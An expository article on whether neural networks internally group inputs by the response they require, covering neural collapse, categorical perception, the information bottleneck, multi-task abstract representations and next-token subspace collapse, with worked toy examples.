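# Whether neural networks group inputs into classes by the responses they call for

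## What it means for a network to sort inputs by the response they call for

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters, that turns an input such as a photograph or a passage of text into an output such as a label or a guess at the next word. A well-trained network gives the same output for many different inputs. Photographs of thousands of different dogs all yield the label "dog", and many unfinished sentences call for the same next word. It is less clear whether the network's internal activity groups together the inputs that need the same answer, or whether it keeps them apart or groups them in some other way and reaches the shared answer only at the last step. Researchers in machine learning, neuroscience and philosophy have worked on this problem, and they disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what "grouping" and "response"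 mean.

### Inside a network

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and puts out another, and the list that an input produces at a given layer is its *representation* at that layer. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) uses nearly the smallest possible example, a network that multiplies an input vector $x$ by a matrix $W_1$ to get a representation $h = W_1x$, then multiplies $h$ by a second matrix $W_2$ to get the output $W_2h$. Practical networks have many more layers, with non-linear functions between them, but they can still be cut in two at any layer. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) calls the part before the cut the representation map, $R$, and the part after it the task map, $T$, so the whole network is $f(x) = T(R(x))$. Since $f$ describes only which answer the network gives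 to each input, whether the network groups inputs on the way to those answers is a question about $R$.

Training sets the parameters. Engineers start from random values, run the network on examples and compute a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs fall from the required ones. Gradient descent then works out, for every parameter at once, which direction of change lowers the loss, and takes a small step that way:

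$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of all parameters, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the step size. The cycle repeats many thousands of times. The loss in its basic form depends only on outputs and has no term for how representations are arranged, so any grouping inside the network is a by-product.

Language models learn from text in the same way. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point, the network uses the tokens so far to assign a probability to every token that could come next. This task is called next-token prediction.

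To find out what a network has learned, researchers test it on *held-out inputs*, which are not used in training. A network that does well on them has probably done more than store its training examples. Researchers also train *probes*, small separate models that read some property off the network's representations, such as whether a photograph shows an outdoor scene. If a probe succeeds, the representations carry information about that property, though the network may not use it.

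### Response classes

The *response* is whatever training teaches the network to produce for an input: a label, an action, the next token or a whole continuation. Write $r(x)$ for the response that input $x$ requires. Two inputs belong to the same *response class* when their required responses are equal:

$$x \sim x' \iff r(x) = r(x')$$

Mathematicians call this an equivalence relation. Every input is equivalent to itself, the relation holds in both directions, and if $x$ is equivalent to $x'$ and $x'$ to $x''$, then $x$ is equivalent to $x''$. Any such relation divides the inputs into classes so that each input belongs to exactly one. Any function that gives several inputs the same output, whether or not it is a neural network, divides its inputs this way, as *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks* (2025) explains.

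The classes depend on what counts as the response. A spaniel and a terrier fall into different classes if the task is to name a dog's breed, but into the same class if the task is to tell dogs from cats. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) gives the general rule that when a coarse task $Y'$ is a function of a finer task $Y$, a representation that keeps the information needed for $Y$ also keeps the information needed for $Y'$, though the reverse isn't always true. In the limiting case, the task is to reproduce the input, so every input is in its own class.

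An image classifier's possible responses are the labels on its list, but it is much less obvious what counts as a language model's response. It could be the next token, the full set of probabilities over next tokens, or all the text that might follow.

### A walker on a line

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy world small enough to work out by hand. In its largest version, a walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions. At each move it steps left (L), stays put (S) or steps right (R), but it cannot step off either end. The network receives only strings of moves, such as RRSL, and learns to predict the next move.

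The *state* is the situation a string of moves leads to, regardless of the route. On the line, the state is the walker's position. For example, R, SR and RRL all end at position 2. For each position, the table lists the legal moves and the illegal pairs of moves.

| Position | Legal next moves | Illegal pairs of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S, R | LL, LS, LR, SL |
| 2 | L, S, R | LL |
| 3 | L, S, R | none |
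| 4 | L, S, R | RR |
| 5 | L, S | RL, RS, RR, SR |

Sorting strings by their legal next moves gives three classes: {1}, {2, 3, 4} and {5}. This is the *next-token partition*, which groups states by their allowed next tokens. Sorting by exact probabilities would not separate positions 2, 3 and 4 either, because Vafa and colleagues generate their strings by choosing evenly among the legal moves. Each move therefore has a one-in-three chance at all three positions.

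Sorting by legal pairs of moves separates all five positions. The walker can go twice in either direction from position 3, but cannot go left twice from position 2 or right twice from position 4. Pairs are not enough on a longer line. Looking $k$ moves ahead distinguishes the $k$ positions nearest each end but groups the rest together, so telling all $N$ positions on a line apart requires looking at least $(N-1)/2$ moves ahead.

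Automata theory, the study of simple machines that read strings, sets no limit on look-ahead. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, gives the standard definition that two strings are Nerode-equivalent when the same continuations are allowed after both. On the line, the Nerode classes are exactly the five positions. So if the response is the whole set of allowed continuations, response classes and states are the same.

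The next-token partition can be far coarser than the partition by state. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, describe a game in which players drop disks into seven columns until the grid is full, and the only illegal move is to play in a full column. A "model" that always gives the seven columns equal probability holds no information about the board, yet in a grid of 1,000 rows its predictions are legal in more than 99% of states.

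In the same 2024 paper, Vafa and colleagues prove that a model that correctly predicts the next token after *every* possible string also gets every longer continuation right. Such a model must distinguish position 2 from position 4 at some point, because one more step right from position 4 brings the walker to the wall. When it must do so depends on the network's design. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries forward only its current representation, so it must preserve the difference at every step. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, can use the whole string for each prediction, so it could in principle work out the position only when the prediction depends on it.

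*Memorisation* is producing the right response for trained inputs by storing those cases, with no rule that covers new members of the class. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares it to a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and is no help with 13 × 12. On the line, a memoriser has one class per string, and the number of legal strings grows quickly with length, from 2 of one move to 5 of two moves and 14,411 of ten. The training strings in the 2025 study had up to 100 moves. There are more than $10^{43}$ legal strings of 100 moves, so a held-out string of that length is practically certain to be new.

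### The triviality objection

Any network that answers correctly groups inputs by response at its output, because if $f(x)$ equals $r(x)$ for every input, then inputs in the same response class get the same output by definition. Even a network that only memorises answers does this on the inputs it has stored. The statement that a network sorts inputs by the response they call for is therefore true of every successful network, but it doesn't explain how any of them works.

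The claim that a network sorts inputs by response can be trivial even when it is about the network's internal representations. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, recall the "triviality arguments" of Hilary Putnam and John Searle, which hold that if almost any mapping between physical states and the steps of a computation is allowed, then almost any object carries out almost any computation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a similar result for neural networks. Under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently complicated translation from representations to an algorithm's variables will match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, their translations perfectly matched an algorithm for a simple language task to language models that had learned nothing, since their parameters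 were still random. A powerful enough decoder will likewise find response classes in nearly any network, because the decoder itself sorts the inputs.

If inputs in a class had to have *identical* representations, language models would almost never group anything. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard transformer, with random starting parameters and ordinary gradient descent, two different prompts get different final representations with probability one. Billions of comparisons in six language models found no two prompts with the same representation. Grouping in such a model therefore has to mean that the representations of inputs in a class lie close together, or that the later layers treat them alike. Closeness comes in degrees, and it is not an equivalence relation, since $a$ can lie near $b$ and $b$ near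 $c$ while $a$ and $c$ are far apart. Finding classes by distance also requires choosing a measure and a cut-off, and a different choice might give different classes.

### What would make the claim substantial

To be worth testing, the claim must be that a network groups inputs internally, before the output, including inputs that were not in its training set. The network must also use the grouping to produce its answer, and something new it learns about one member of a class must carry over to the others. A network could meet one of these requirements without meeting the rest.

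A network can produce the same correct outputs with many different internal representations. In the two-layer linear network of Braun and colleagues, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $Q$, changes the representations but leaves every output the same. Two inputs with the same output also don't need similar representations, because $W_2$ can map the difference between them to zero. Braun and colleagues even chose parameters that solved a task of placing items in a hierarchy while the items' representations traced the shape of an elephant. Additional constraints reduce this freedom. Among solutions with the smallest possible weights, the training data alone determine how similar the representations are to one another, and a network that has to tolerate random disturbances to its parameters also needs representations shaped by the task. The proofs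 cover linear networks, but simulations of non-linear ones agreed. Since success at the task does not guarantee that a network groups inputs internally by response, finding such grouping is evidence about what training favours.

Testing a network on held-out inputs can reveal whether it has only memorised its training examples. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) tracked a network as it moved from memorisation to a general solution. They trained a recurrent network on strings of up to ten 0s and 1s to report whether the number of 1s was odd. At first its internal states grew into a tree, with a separate state for each string. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge, and every pair that merged agreed on all possible future outputs. After enough mergers, the network was right on strings far longer than those in training, up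 to 10,000 symbols, the longest tested. Its answers on the training strings alone would barely have revealed this change. However, accuracy on held-out inputs is not enough to establish how a network groups inputs internally, because Braun and colleagues found that a network can have low error on new inputs without its representations reflecting the task.

*Use and usability* (2026) argues that information in one part of a system may not deserve the name "representation" if it never reaches the other parts, because it then has no role in behaviour. Probes are weak evidence of use because, as Vafa and colleagues point out, many different groupings may be readable from the same representations, and a probe cannot show which of them the network relies on. Researchers can test this with an *intervention*, in which they change a representation inside a running network and observe the effect on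 the output. Suppose the network is processing RRRR, which ends at position 5, where R is illegal, and the researcher swaps in the representation from RR, which ends at position 3. If the network relies on what was swapped, it should now offer R as a next move, which is wrong for the string it received but right for the class that was swapped in. Swapping position 3 for position 2 should leave the next move unchanged whether the network uses three groups or five, so telling these groupings apart requires following the walker for at least two moves.

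Philosophers disagree about how much such errors matter. Geiger and colleagues require a genuine representation to carry information, be useful in the task, and be capable of being wrong. Yetman rejects the last requirement, arguing that an accurate map can mislead a traveller and a mostly inaccurate one can be good enough for the highways. Yetman also objects to defining representation relative to a single task, since a map of Toronto should help with any journey across the city, including ones its owner has never made.

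Vafa and colleagues (2025) use new learning to test whether a network groups together strings that lead to the same state. They give each state a random label, 0 or 1, train the network a little further on a hundred labelled strings, and check whether it gives the same label to other strings that lead to the same state. If the network learns a label for RR and also gives it to RSR, which ends at the same position, that is some evidence that it treats the two strings as the same. Because the labels are random, the network could not have learned them from the original task.

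### Three views

According to the response-class view, training makes the representations of inputs that need the same answer more alike. In classifiers, the extreme form of this is called neural collapse. According to the structure view, networks track features of the input or of the situation that produced it, and keep more information than the next answer needs. This perhaps even includes a belief state, which is a summary of the past sufficient to predict the whole future. According to the memorisation view, networks store particular cases and have no general rule for the class.

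For a network that predicts the next move on the line, these views predict three groups, five groups and one group per string. A real network need not fit just one view, and its layers may fit different ones. The response-class view and the structure view predict different numbers of groups only if the response is a single move. If the response is everything the walker could do from then on, both predict five, so no experiment on the line could distinguish them by counting groups.

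## The view that training merges inputs with the same answer

Classifiers are the best case for the response-class view. Their responses come from a short, fixed list of labels, so it is clear which inputs belong together, and researchers can measure whether training draws the representations of those inputs closer. Researchers started with networks of fewer than thirty units.

### Eight lines and two names

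People see two shades of yellow as more alike than a yellow and a green, even when both pairs differ by the same amount in wavelength. Psychologists call this effect categorical perception. It makes differences within a category look smaller than they are and differences across a boundary look larger. Harnad, Hanson and Lubin (1991) looked for the same effect in a small network in *Categorical Perception and the Evolution of Supervised Learning in Neural Nets*.

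Their stimuli were eight "lines" of lengths 1 to 8, each coded as a pattern over eight input units. In a "place" code, line 4 is 00010000, and any two lines differ by the same amount. In a "thermometer" code, line 4 is 11110000, so lines of similar length have similar patterns. The researchers also tried blurring each pattern into neighbouring units and exaggerating its edges, which made six codes.

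The network had a layer of 2 to 12 hidden units between input and output, and the activations of these units are the representation. Harnad and colleagues first trained the network only to reproduce its input, and measured the distance between the representations of every pair of lines. They then trained it to name the lines as well as reproduce them, using one extra output unit to give lines 1–4 one name and lines 5–8 another. Any change in the distances after this second training shows the effect of learning the names.

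With all six codes, distances shrank within the categories and grew between them. The effect persisted with twelve hidden units, so it was not caused by squeezing eight lines through too few units. A smaller version was already present when a network had only just separated the two categories, so overtraining was not the cause either. But when the researchers compared networks that had learned only to reproduce the lines with separate networks that had learned both tasks, the effect was much weaker and did not appear with every code.

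Harnad and colleagues traced the warping to the way these networks learn. Learning to reproduce the lines pushes their representations apart, often into the corners of the space that the hidden units can reach. To name the lines, the network then needs a flat boundary between lines 1–4 and lines 5–8, and some representations have to move to make room for it. The push is strongest near the boundary and fades quickly with distance.

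*Learned Categorical Perception in Neural Nets* (1995), by the same researchers, reports the same pattern with twelve lines and three categories. In one version, they taught the network names for only the shortest and longest lines of each category. The network then put the lines in between into the right categories with a blurred thermometer code, but not with the plain place code. So training drew together the lines that shared a name, but a new line joined them only if its input pattern already resembled theirs.

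These networks could never merge a category completely, because they still had to reproduce every line. Thériault, Pérez-Gay and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-induced categorical perception in a neural network model*, considered it an open question whether categorising depends on the warping or merely produces it. *Categorical Perception* (2020) reported the warping in deep networks too, where it was almost absent in the first layers and strong in the last.

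### Neural collapse

The merging can go much further in image classifiers trained only to classify. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied the effects of continuing to train a network after it labels practically every training image correctly. The loss is still above zero at that point because the training target is a *one-hot label*, which assigns one to the correct class and zero to the others, and the network's probabilities only approach those values. Gradient descent therefore keeps changing the parameters.

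Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks from three families of image classifier on seven standard datasets, ranging from handwritten digits to the photographs of ImageNet. To describe what they found, let $h_{k,i}$ be the last-layer representation of training image $i$ in class $k$, let $\mu_k$ be the mean representation of that class, and let $\mu_G$ be the mean over all $K$ classes. The final step of the network gives each class a score, $w_k \cdot h + b_k$, and picks the class with the highest. *Neural collapse* consists of four changes late in training:

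- The representations of a class converge to their mean, so $h_{k,i} \to \mu_k$ for every training image in the class.
- The class means become equally spaced. Measured from $\mu_G$, they all have the same length, and the cosine of the angle between any two approaches $-1/(K-1)$, which is as far apart as $K$ equally spaced directions can be.
- The weights of the final step line up with the class means, so $w_k$ becomes proportional to $\mu_k - \mu_G$.
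- The network's choice becomes the class with the nearest mean: $\arg\max_k (w_k \cdot h + b_k) = \arg\min_k \|h - \mu_k\|$.

With two classes, the means sit at opposite ends of a line. With three, they form an equilateral triangle, and with ten, every pair is about 96 degrees apart. This spacing does not depend on how similar the classes are. If the labels include cats, dogs and trucks, then under full collapse the mean for cats is as far from the mean for dogs as from the mean for trucks.

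The main findings are the convergence to class means and the equal spacing of those means. Papyan and colleagues proved that once both hold, an optimal final step must line up with the means and choose the nearest one.

The merging came with only modest gains in accuracy on new images. Between the point of zero training error and the end of training, accuracy on held-out images rose in 18 of the 21 pairings of network and dataset, and the median change was a gain of about a third of a percentage point. It fell in the other three pairings, including two of the three on ImageNet, where one network dropped from 65.0% to 62.4%. However, by the end of training it took larger changes to an image to alter the label a network gave it.

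*Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* objects that measurements of deep networks' feature layers and of the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing in the brain, do not support collapse as a general description of networks. The disagreement may be partly about degree, because collapse is a limit that training approaches and a network can stop well short of it. Papyan and colleagues also measured the convergence on training images, in the last layer, after hundreds of passes through the data. Their result doesn't imply that held-out images converge as tightly, or that the small differences left within a class are meaningless.

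### Why merging lowers the loss

There is a short argument for why same-label representations should converge. It uses a simplification from *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020), which treats the last-layer representations as free variables. The optimiser can place each one wherever it likes, as if the earlier layers could send any image anywhere. In the version in *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Feature Model* (2024), training solves

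$$\min_{W,H}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k} \ell_k(Wh_{k,i}) + \frac{\lambda_W}{2}\|W\|^2 + \frac{\lambda_H}{2}\|H\|^2$$

Here $H$ is the collection of all the representations, $W$ holds the weights of the final step, $n_k$ is the number of images in class $k$, and $N$ is the total number of images. The terms with $\lambda_W$ and $\lambda_H$ penalise large weights and large representations. The loss $\ell_k$ is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In terms of the scores $z$, it is

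$$\ell_k(z) = \log \sum_{j} e^{z_j} - z_k$$

This function is convex, which means that the loss at the average of several score vectors is never higher than the average of their losses. The scores $Wh$ are linear in $h$, so the loss is convex in the representations as well. Now replace every representation in class $k$ with the class average, $\bar h_k$. By convexity (Jensen's inequality), the cross-entropy cannot go up:

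$$\ell_k(W\bar h_k) \le \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i} \ell_k(Wh_{k,i})$$

The penalty on size goes down, because the average squared length of a set of vectors is the squared length of their mean plus their spread around it:

$$\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_i \|h_{k,i}\|^2 = \|\bar h_k\|^2 + \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_i \|h_{k,i} - \bar h_k\|^2$$

Averaging within each class removes the last term, so any arrangement in which members of a class differ can be improved, and the best one puts each class at a single point.

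In a small example with two classes, each input's representation is a single number, the correct class's score minus the other class's score. Two dog photographs with representations of 1 and 3 have losses of 0.313 and 0.049, an average of 0.181. Moving both representations to 2 lowers the average loss to 0.127 and the average squared size of the representations from 5 to 4.

The averaging step also works for classes of unequal size, and *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data* (2023) uses it there. The proof of equal spacing is longer. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) shows that at the optimum, the weight vectors of the final step have equal lengths, and the cosine between every pair is $-1/(K-1)$.

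The penalty on size merges some representations that the cross-entropy can leave apart. The final step can map the difference between two representations to zero, as in the linear networks of Braun and colleagues, and then moving them together leaves every score unchanged. *Neural Collapse* (2022), a review of the field, similarly notes that a whole subspace of representations yields the same scores, and that a limit on their size singles out one of them. So some of the merging comes from the penalty on size rather than from the need to answer correctly.

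This argument does not involve the input $x$, so it applies equally to photographs, sounds and strings of moves. This helps explain why Papyan and colleagues found the same geometry across such different networks and datasets. But for the same reason, the argument would hold just as well if someone had assigned the labels at random, and it implies nothing about images outside the training set. It applies equally to a network that has learned to recognise dogs and to one that has stored a list of dog photographs.

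In a real network the representations can't be chosen independently, because the same parameters produce all of them through $h = R(x)$. Engineers also usually penalise the size of the parameters ("weight decay") rather than the size of the representations. More recent proofs deal with real architectures. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) cites a 2025 proof of collapse in wide networks trained with weight decay, and *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) cites a proof that collapse is globally optimal in deep transformers and residual networks when training penalises size. These results make it much harder to dismiss collapse as an artefact of the simplified model. However, a proof about the best fit to the training data doesn't establish where the network will put a new input.

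### The information bottleneck

Another line of work describes merging as a loss of information. Mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If $X$ is the input, $Y$ the label and $T$ the representation, the *information bottleneck* principle is to choose $T$ so as to maximise

$$I(T;Y) - \beta^{-1} I(X;T)$$

The aim is to keep information about the label, $I(T;Y)$, while keeping as little information about the input, $I(X;T)$, as possible, and $\beta$ sets the trade-off between the two. Suppose the inputs are two breeds of dog and two breeds of cat, all equally likely, and the label is the species. A representation that records the breed has $I(X;T) = 2$ bits, while one that records only the species has 1 bit. Both have $I(T;Y) = 1$ bit, so the second is better by this principle. More generally, when the input fully determines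 the label, the representation with the lowest $I(X;T)$ that still predicts the label perfectly records only the response class.

Naftali Tishby and others proposed the principle in 1999. In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that small networks seemed to follow it without being explicitly trained to. Early in training, information about both the input and the label rose. Then, in a longer "compression phase", information about the input fell. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby took this to explain why deep networks do well on new inputs. If the finding held generally, it would strongly support the response-class view, since training alone would remove whatever information the answer did not require.

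Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, tested three parts of this account and found that none holds in general: that training has the two phases, that compression causes good performance on new inputs, and that compression comes from the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a random sample of the training data. Whether a network compressed depended largely on its activation function, the non-linear function that each unit applies to its input. Networks with tanh units compressed, while networks with ReLU units did not but still performed well on new inputs.

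The reason lies partly in how researchers estimate the information. They typically sort activations into bins and count the bins in use. The output of a tanh unit lies between −1 and 1, so as the weights grow, activations pile up in the bins at the two ends and the estimate falls. A ReLU unit passes positive values on unchanged, so its output has no upper limit and doesn't pile up in this way.

A more basic problem is that $I(X;T)$ is either constant or infinite in a network with no internal randomness. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) traces this point to 2019 work by Ziv Goldfeld and others. If different inputs have different representations, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved for prompts in standard transformers, then $T$ determines the input exactly and no information is lost. The experiments measure a binned estimate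 of $I(X;T)$, which falls when representations crowd together. The response-class view is more about this crowding than about information in the strict sense. But activations can crowd towards the ends of a tanh unit's range without being grouped by label.

One finding by Saxe and colleagues does support the view. In the 2019 journal version of their paper, they gave networks inputs with a relevant part and an irrelevant part. The hidden representations compressed the irrelevant part, even when total information about the input kept rising. This happened while the network was learning the task, not in a separate phase afterwards. The paper also reports compression when gradient descent uses the full dataset at every step, so random sampling is not the cause.

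The dispute is unsettled. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) takes the two phases as established and compares their timing with other late changes in training. Westphal and colleagues repeated the comparison between activation functions, using five, and the standard measure showed compression only for tanh. They propose a measure based on *synergy*, the information that parts of the input provide only in combination. (If a label depends on whether two bits differ, neither bit predicts it without the other.) By this measure, networks with any of the five functions show compression. But the new measure captures a different quantity, so this result doesn't show that the original claim was right. It also gives one curve per training run rather than one per layer, so it cannot show where in the network inputs merge.

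Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how well a simple decoder can reconstruct a layer's input from its output, instead of using mutual information. They examined nine image classifiers trained on ImageNet, feeding each layer small patches of its usual input. In seven of the nine, the share of the input's variance that the decoder could recover fell from nearly all in the first layer that combines neighbouring positions to between 10% and 40% in the last such layer.

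Much of this apparent progressive merging may have little to do with learning. The best predictor of recoverability was how much a layer reduces the number of dimensions in its input, which depends heavily on the network's design. When Spiridonov and colleagues replaced a layer's trained weights with random ones, recoverability was sometimes higher and sometimes lower, with no uniform pattern across the networks. A layer can lose information just because it is narrow. Attributing the loss to training therefore requires showing that the trained network discards more information than a random one, or different information.

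### Training on several tasks at once

So far each input has had one label. A network that answers several questions about each input has finer response classes, because two inputs now belong together only if all their answers agree. With $P$ tasks, that means

$$x \sim x' \iff r_p(x) = r_p(x') \;\text{ for every } p = 1, \dots, P$$

Suppose berries vary in colour and shape, and each task is a yes-or-no question whose boundary is a straight line across the plane of colours and shapes. One task gives two classes, two tasks give up to four, and ten give up to 56. Each further task can split some of these classes, and in the limit a class holds a single combination of colour and shape.

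A network could handle 56 classes as 56 unrelated clusters, or it could represent colour and shape separately and work out every answer from them. In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) tested which happens. They scrambled five underlying variables into an input pattern that made them hard to disentangle, with only about 4% of input units active for any one stimulus. They then trained networks on random yes-or-no tasks, each of which split the five-dimensional space in two with a flat boundary.

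To test whether a network had recovered the variables, Johnston and Fusi measured *cross-condition generalisation*, which means training a simple classifier on the network's representations from some conditions and testing it on others. For example, a classifier could be trained to tell red berries from blue using only round berries, then tested on long ones. It will succeed if the network represents colour in the same way for both shapes. Johnston and Fusi trained their classifier on a new task in one half of the space of variables and tested it in the other half.

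With a single task, the representations collapsed onto the one dimension that gave the answer, much as in neural collapse with two classes. The classifier did badly because the representations had lost most of the information a new task would need. As the number of tasks grew, the five variables reappeared in the representations. With eight tasks, the classifier was more than 90% correct on the unseen half. With nine, a linear formula fitted on one half explained over 80% of the variance in the variables' exact values on the other half. The training labels showed only which side of a boundary each stimulus was on, so the networks had recovered quantities that were not in the labels.

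Johnston and Fusi explain this by the number of main dimensions along which the correct answers vary. For $P$ tasks on $D$ variables, that number is roughly $\min(P, D)$, because all the answers depend on the same $D$ variables. Gradient descent strengthens the part of the representation that has this shared structure. To test this explanation, they used tasks without shared structure, dividing the space into a grid and randomly assigning each cell to one of two categories. Networks trained only on these grid tasks did not recover the variables, but networks trained on 15 of the ordinary tasks largely did, even with more than 45 grid tasks added.

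The grid experiment is good evidence that responses shape representations. The stimuli came from the same five variables throughout, and the networks recovered those variables only when the required answers depended on them.

A more direct measure of this geometry is the *parallelism score*. Take the change in representation from a blue round berry to a red round one, and the change from a blue long berry to a red long one:

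$$v_1 = h(\text{red, round}) - h(\text{blue, round}), \qquad v_2 = h(\text{red, long}) - h(\text{blue, long})$$

The score is the cosine of the angle between $v_1$ and $v_2$, averaged over all such pairs when there are more than two contexts. A score of 1 means that changing the colour moves the representation in the same direction whatever the shape. Chung and Abbott (2021) point out in *Neural population geometry* that a representation can be abstract in this sense without discarding the other variables. This differs from neural collapse, which discards everything except the label.

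*Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* (Ito, Klinger and colleagues, 2022) used the parallelism score in a task with 64 contexts, each combining three rules: which feature of the stimuli to attend to, which logical test to apply, and which finger to respond with. Networks that had practised only simpler tasks, with one or two rules at a time, scored 92% on the three-rule contexts without training on them. Networks without that practice scored 23%, about chance. During practice, the parallelism score and accuracy on the full task rose together, with a correlation of 0.88. Both increase with training, so the correlation doesn't establish that the parallel geometry produced the accuracy.

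Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) proved in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* that a network must recover the variables under certain conditions. Their network receives a series of noisy observations of a point in $D$ dimensions and reports, for each task, the probability that the point lies on a given side of a flat boundary. The probability is near one half when the point is close to the boundary and moves towards 0 or 1 as the point gets further away, so each correct probability reveals a distance. When there are at least $D$ tasks and their boundaries face in enough different directions, the distances fix the location of the point, much as distances from several walls fix a position in a room. The proof requires noise, because without it the correct answers would all be 0 or 1 and would show only which side the point is on.

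In recurrent networks trained on two-dimensional versions of the task, a linear decoder fitted on three quarters of the space explained 96% of the variance in the remaining quarter. Transformers did almost perfectly once there were as many tasks as dimensions.

This theorem reconciles the response-class view with the structure view. Many different points would share the same set of yes-or-no answers, but Vafidis and colleagues require exact probabilities on enough tasks. Two equally long series of observations call for the same probabilities only if they support the same estimate of where the point is, so a network that grouped inputs strictly by response would also group them by the situation behind them.

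## The same view applied to models that predict the next word

The text that a language model has received so far is called the *context*. The merging argument from classifiers needs some changes before it applies to contexts, because a context can continue in many ways, whereas a training photograph has one correct label.

*Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) gave early evidence that a network learning to predict words also groups them into classes. Elman trained a recurrent network on 10,000 random sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", using a vocabulary of 29 words. The input codes did not indicate which words were nouns and which were verbs. After training, Elman averaged each word's representations across its contexts and clustered the averages. The clusters separated nouns from verbs, animate nouns from inanimate ones, humans from animals, and breakable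 things from edible ones.

Words in these clusters tend to have the same kinds of word after them, but also before them. Tony Plate warned Elman that averaging could therefore produce such clusters without any learning. Elman then clustered all 27,000-plus individual representations and got the same tree, although no two occurrences of a word had identical representations. In another test, Elman switched learning off and put a new word, "zog", wherever "man" could occur, and "zog" took the place of "man" in the tree. The network had no training on what follows "zog", so this placement must have come from the words before it.

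### Contexts with several possible next words

Let $\hat p_{j,z}$ be the share of times that token $z$ comes after context $j$ in the training text, and let $q_{j,z}$ be the probability that the model gives it. The cross-entropy for that context is

$$\ell_j = -\sum_z \hat p_{j,z}\log q_{j,z}$$

The prediction loss is lowest when $q$ equals $\hat p$, and its minimum is above zero if more than one token can follow. If two equally common contexts have exactly the same next-token probabilities, the averaging argument still applies, and merging their representations lowers the penalty on size without raising the prediction loss. If their probabilities differ, giving them the same representation would make the prediction wrong for at least one of them.

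Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, proved that a weaker kind of merging happens even when contexts have different next-token probabilities. They treated representations as free variables, as in the proofs for classifiers, and let the penalty on size shrink to zero to model training without end. In this limit, representations point in the same direction for contexts with the same *support set*, which is the set of tokens that follow a context at least once in the training text.

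The reason is in the scores that the model gives to tokens. Put them in a matrix $L$ with a row for each token and a column for each context. As the penalty $\lambda$ shrinks,

$$L_\lambda \approx L^{\text{in}} + R(\lambda)\,L^{\text{mm}}, \qquad R(\lambda)\to\infty$$

The first part, $L^{\text{in}}$, encodes the frequencies by setting the gap between the scores of two possible tokens to $\log(\hat p_{j,z}/\hat p_{j,z'})$, which is finite. The second part, $L^{\text{mm}}$, separates possible tokens from impossible ones and depends only on the support sets. Its multiplier grows without limit because a token gets a probability of exactly zero only if its score is infinitely far below the others. The second part therefore eventually dominates the direction of the representations. Zhao and colleagues call this *subspace collapse*, because contexts with the same support set merge only after projection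 onto the subspace that contains $L^{\text{mm}}$. The orthogonal subspace still encodes the frequencies.

The table below gives made-up next-word frequencies for four contexts, in a language with only four possible next words.

| Context | milk | juice | rice | bread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. The boy drank the | 90% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| B. The girl sipped the | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| C. The cook boiled the | 60% | 0 | 40% | 0 |
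| D. The man chewed the | 0 | 0 | 30% | 70% |

To estimate how similar the representations will be, Zhao and colleagues replace every non-zero frequency with 1 and subtract each context's average. With $V$ words in the vocabulary, the inner product of contexts $j$ and $k$ is then

$$|S_j \cap S_k| - \frac{|S_j|\,|S_k|}{V}$$

where $S_j$ is the support set of context $j$. Every support set in the table has two words and $V$ is 4, so the inner product is the number of shared words minus 1. It is also the cosine here, because each context's inner product with itself is 1. A and B share two words and have a cosine of 1, so they merge. A and C share only "milk" and end up at right angles. A and D share nothing and point in opposite directions. In general this method is an approximation, but for this table it gives the exact angles. The frequencies of A and B remain recoverable: the score of "milk"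 exceeds that of "juice" by $\log 9 \approx 2.2$ in A and by 0 in B.

Subspace collapse groups contexts that allow the same next tokens, which is the next-token partition. On the five-position line, it would group strings that end at positions 2, 3 and 4, much as game-playing models group boards that have the same legal moves.

Zhao and colleagues tested the prediction on small transformers. They trained one until its loss was almost at the minimum, using about 3,050 short contexts (about 400 of them distinct) from TinyStories, a collection of simple computer-written children's stories. The similarities between its representations closely matched those they had computed from the text alone. For example, its representations of "boy named Timmy. Timmy" and "kid called Lilly. She" were similar.

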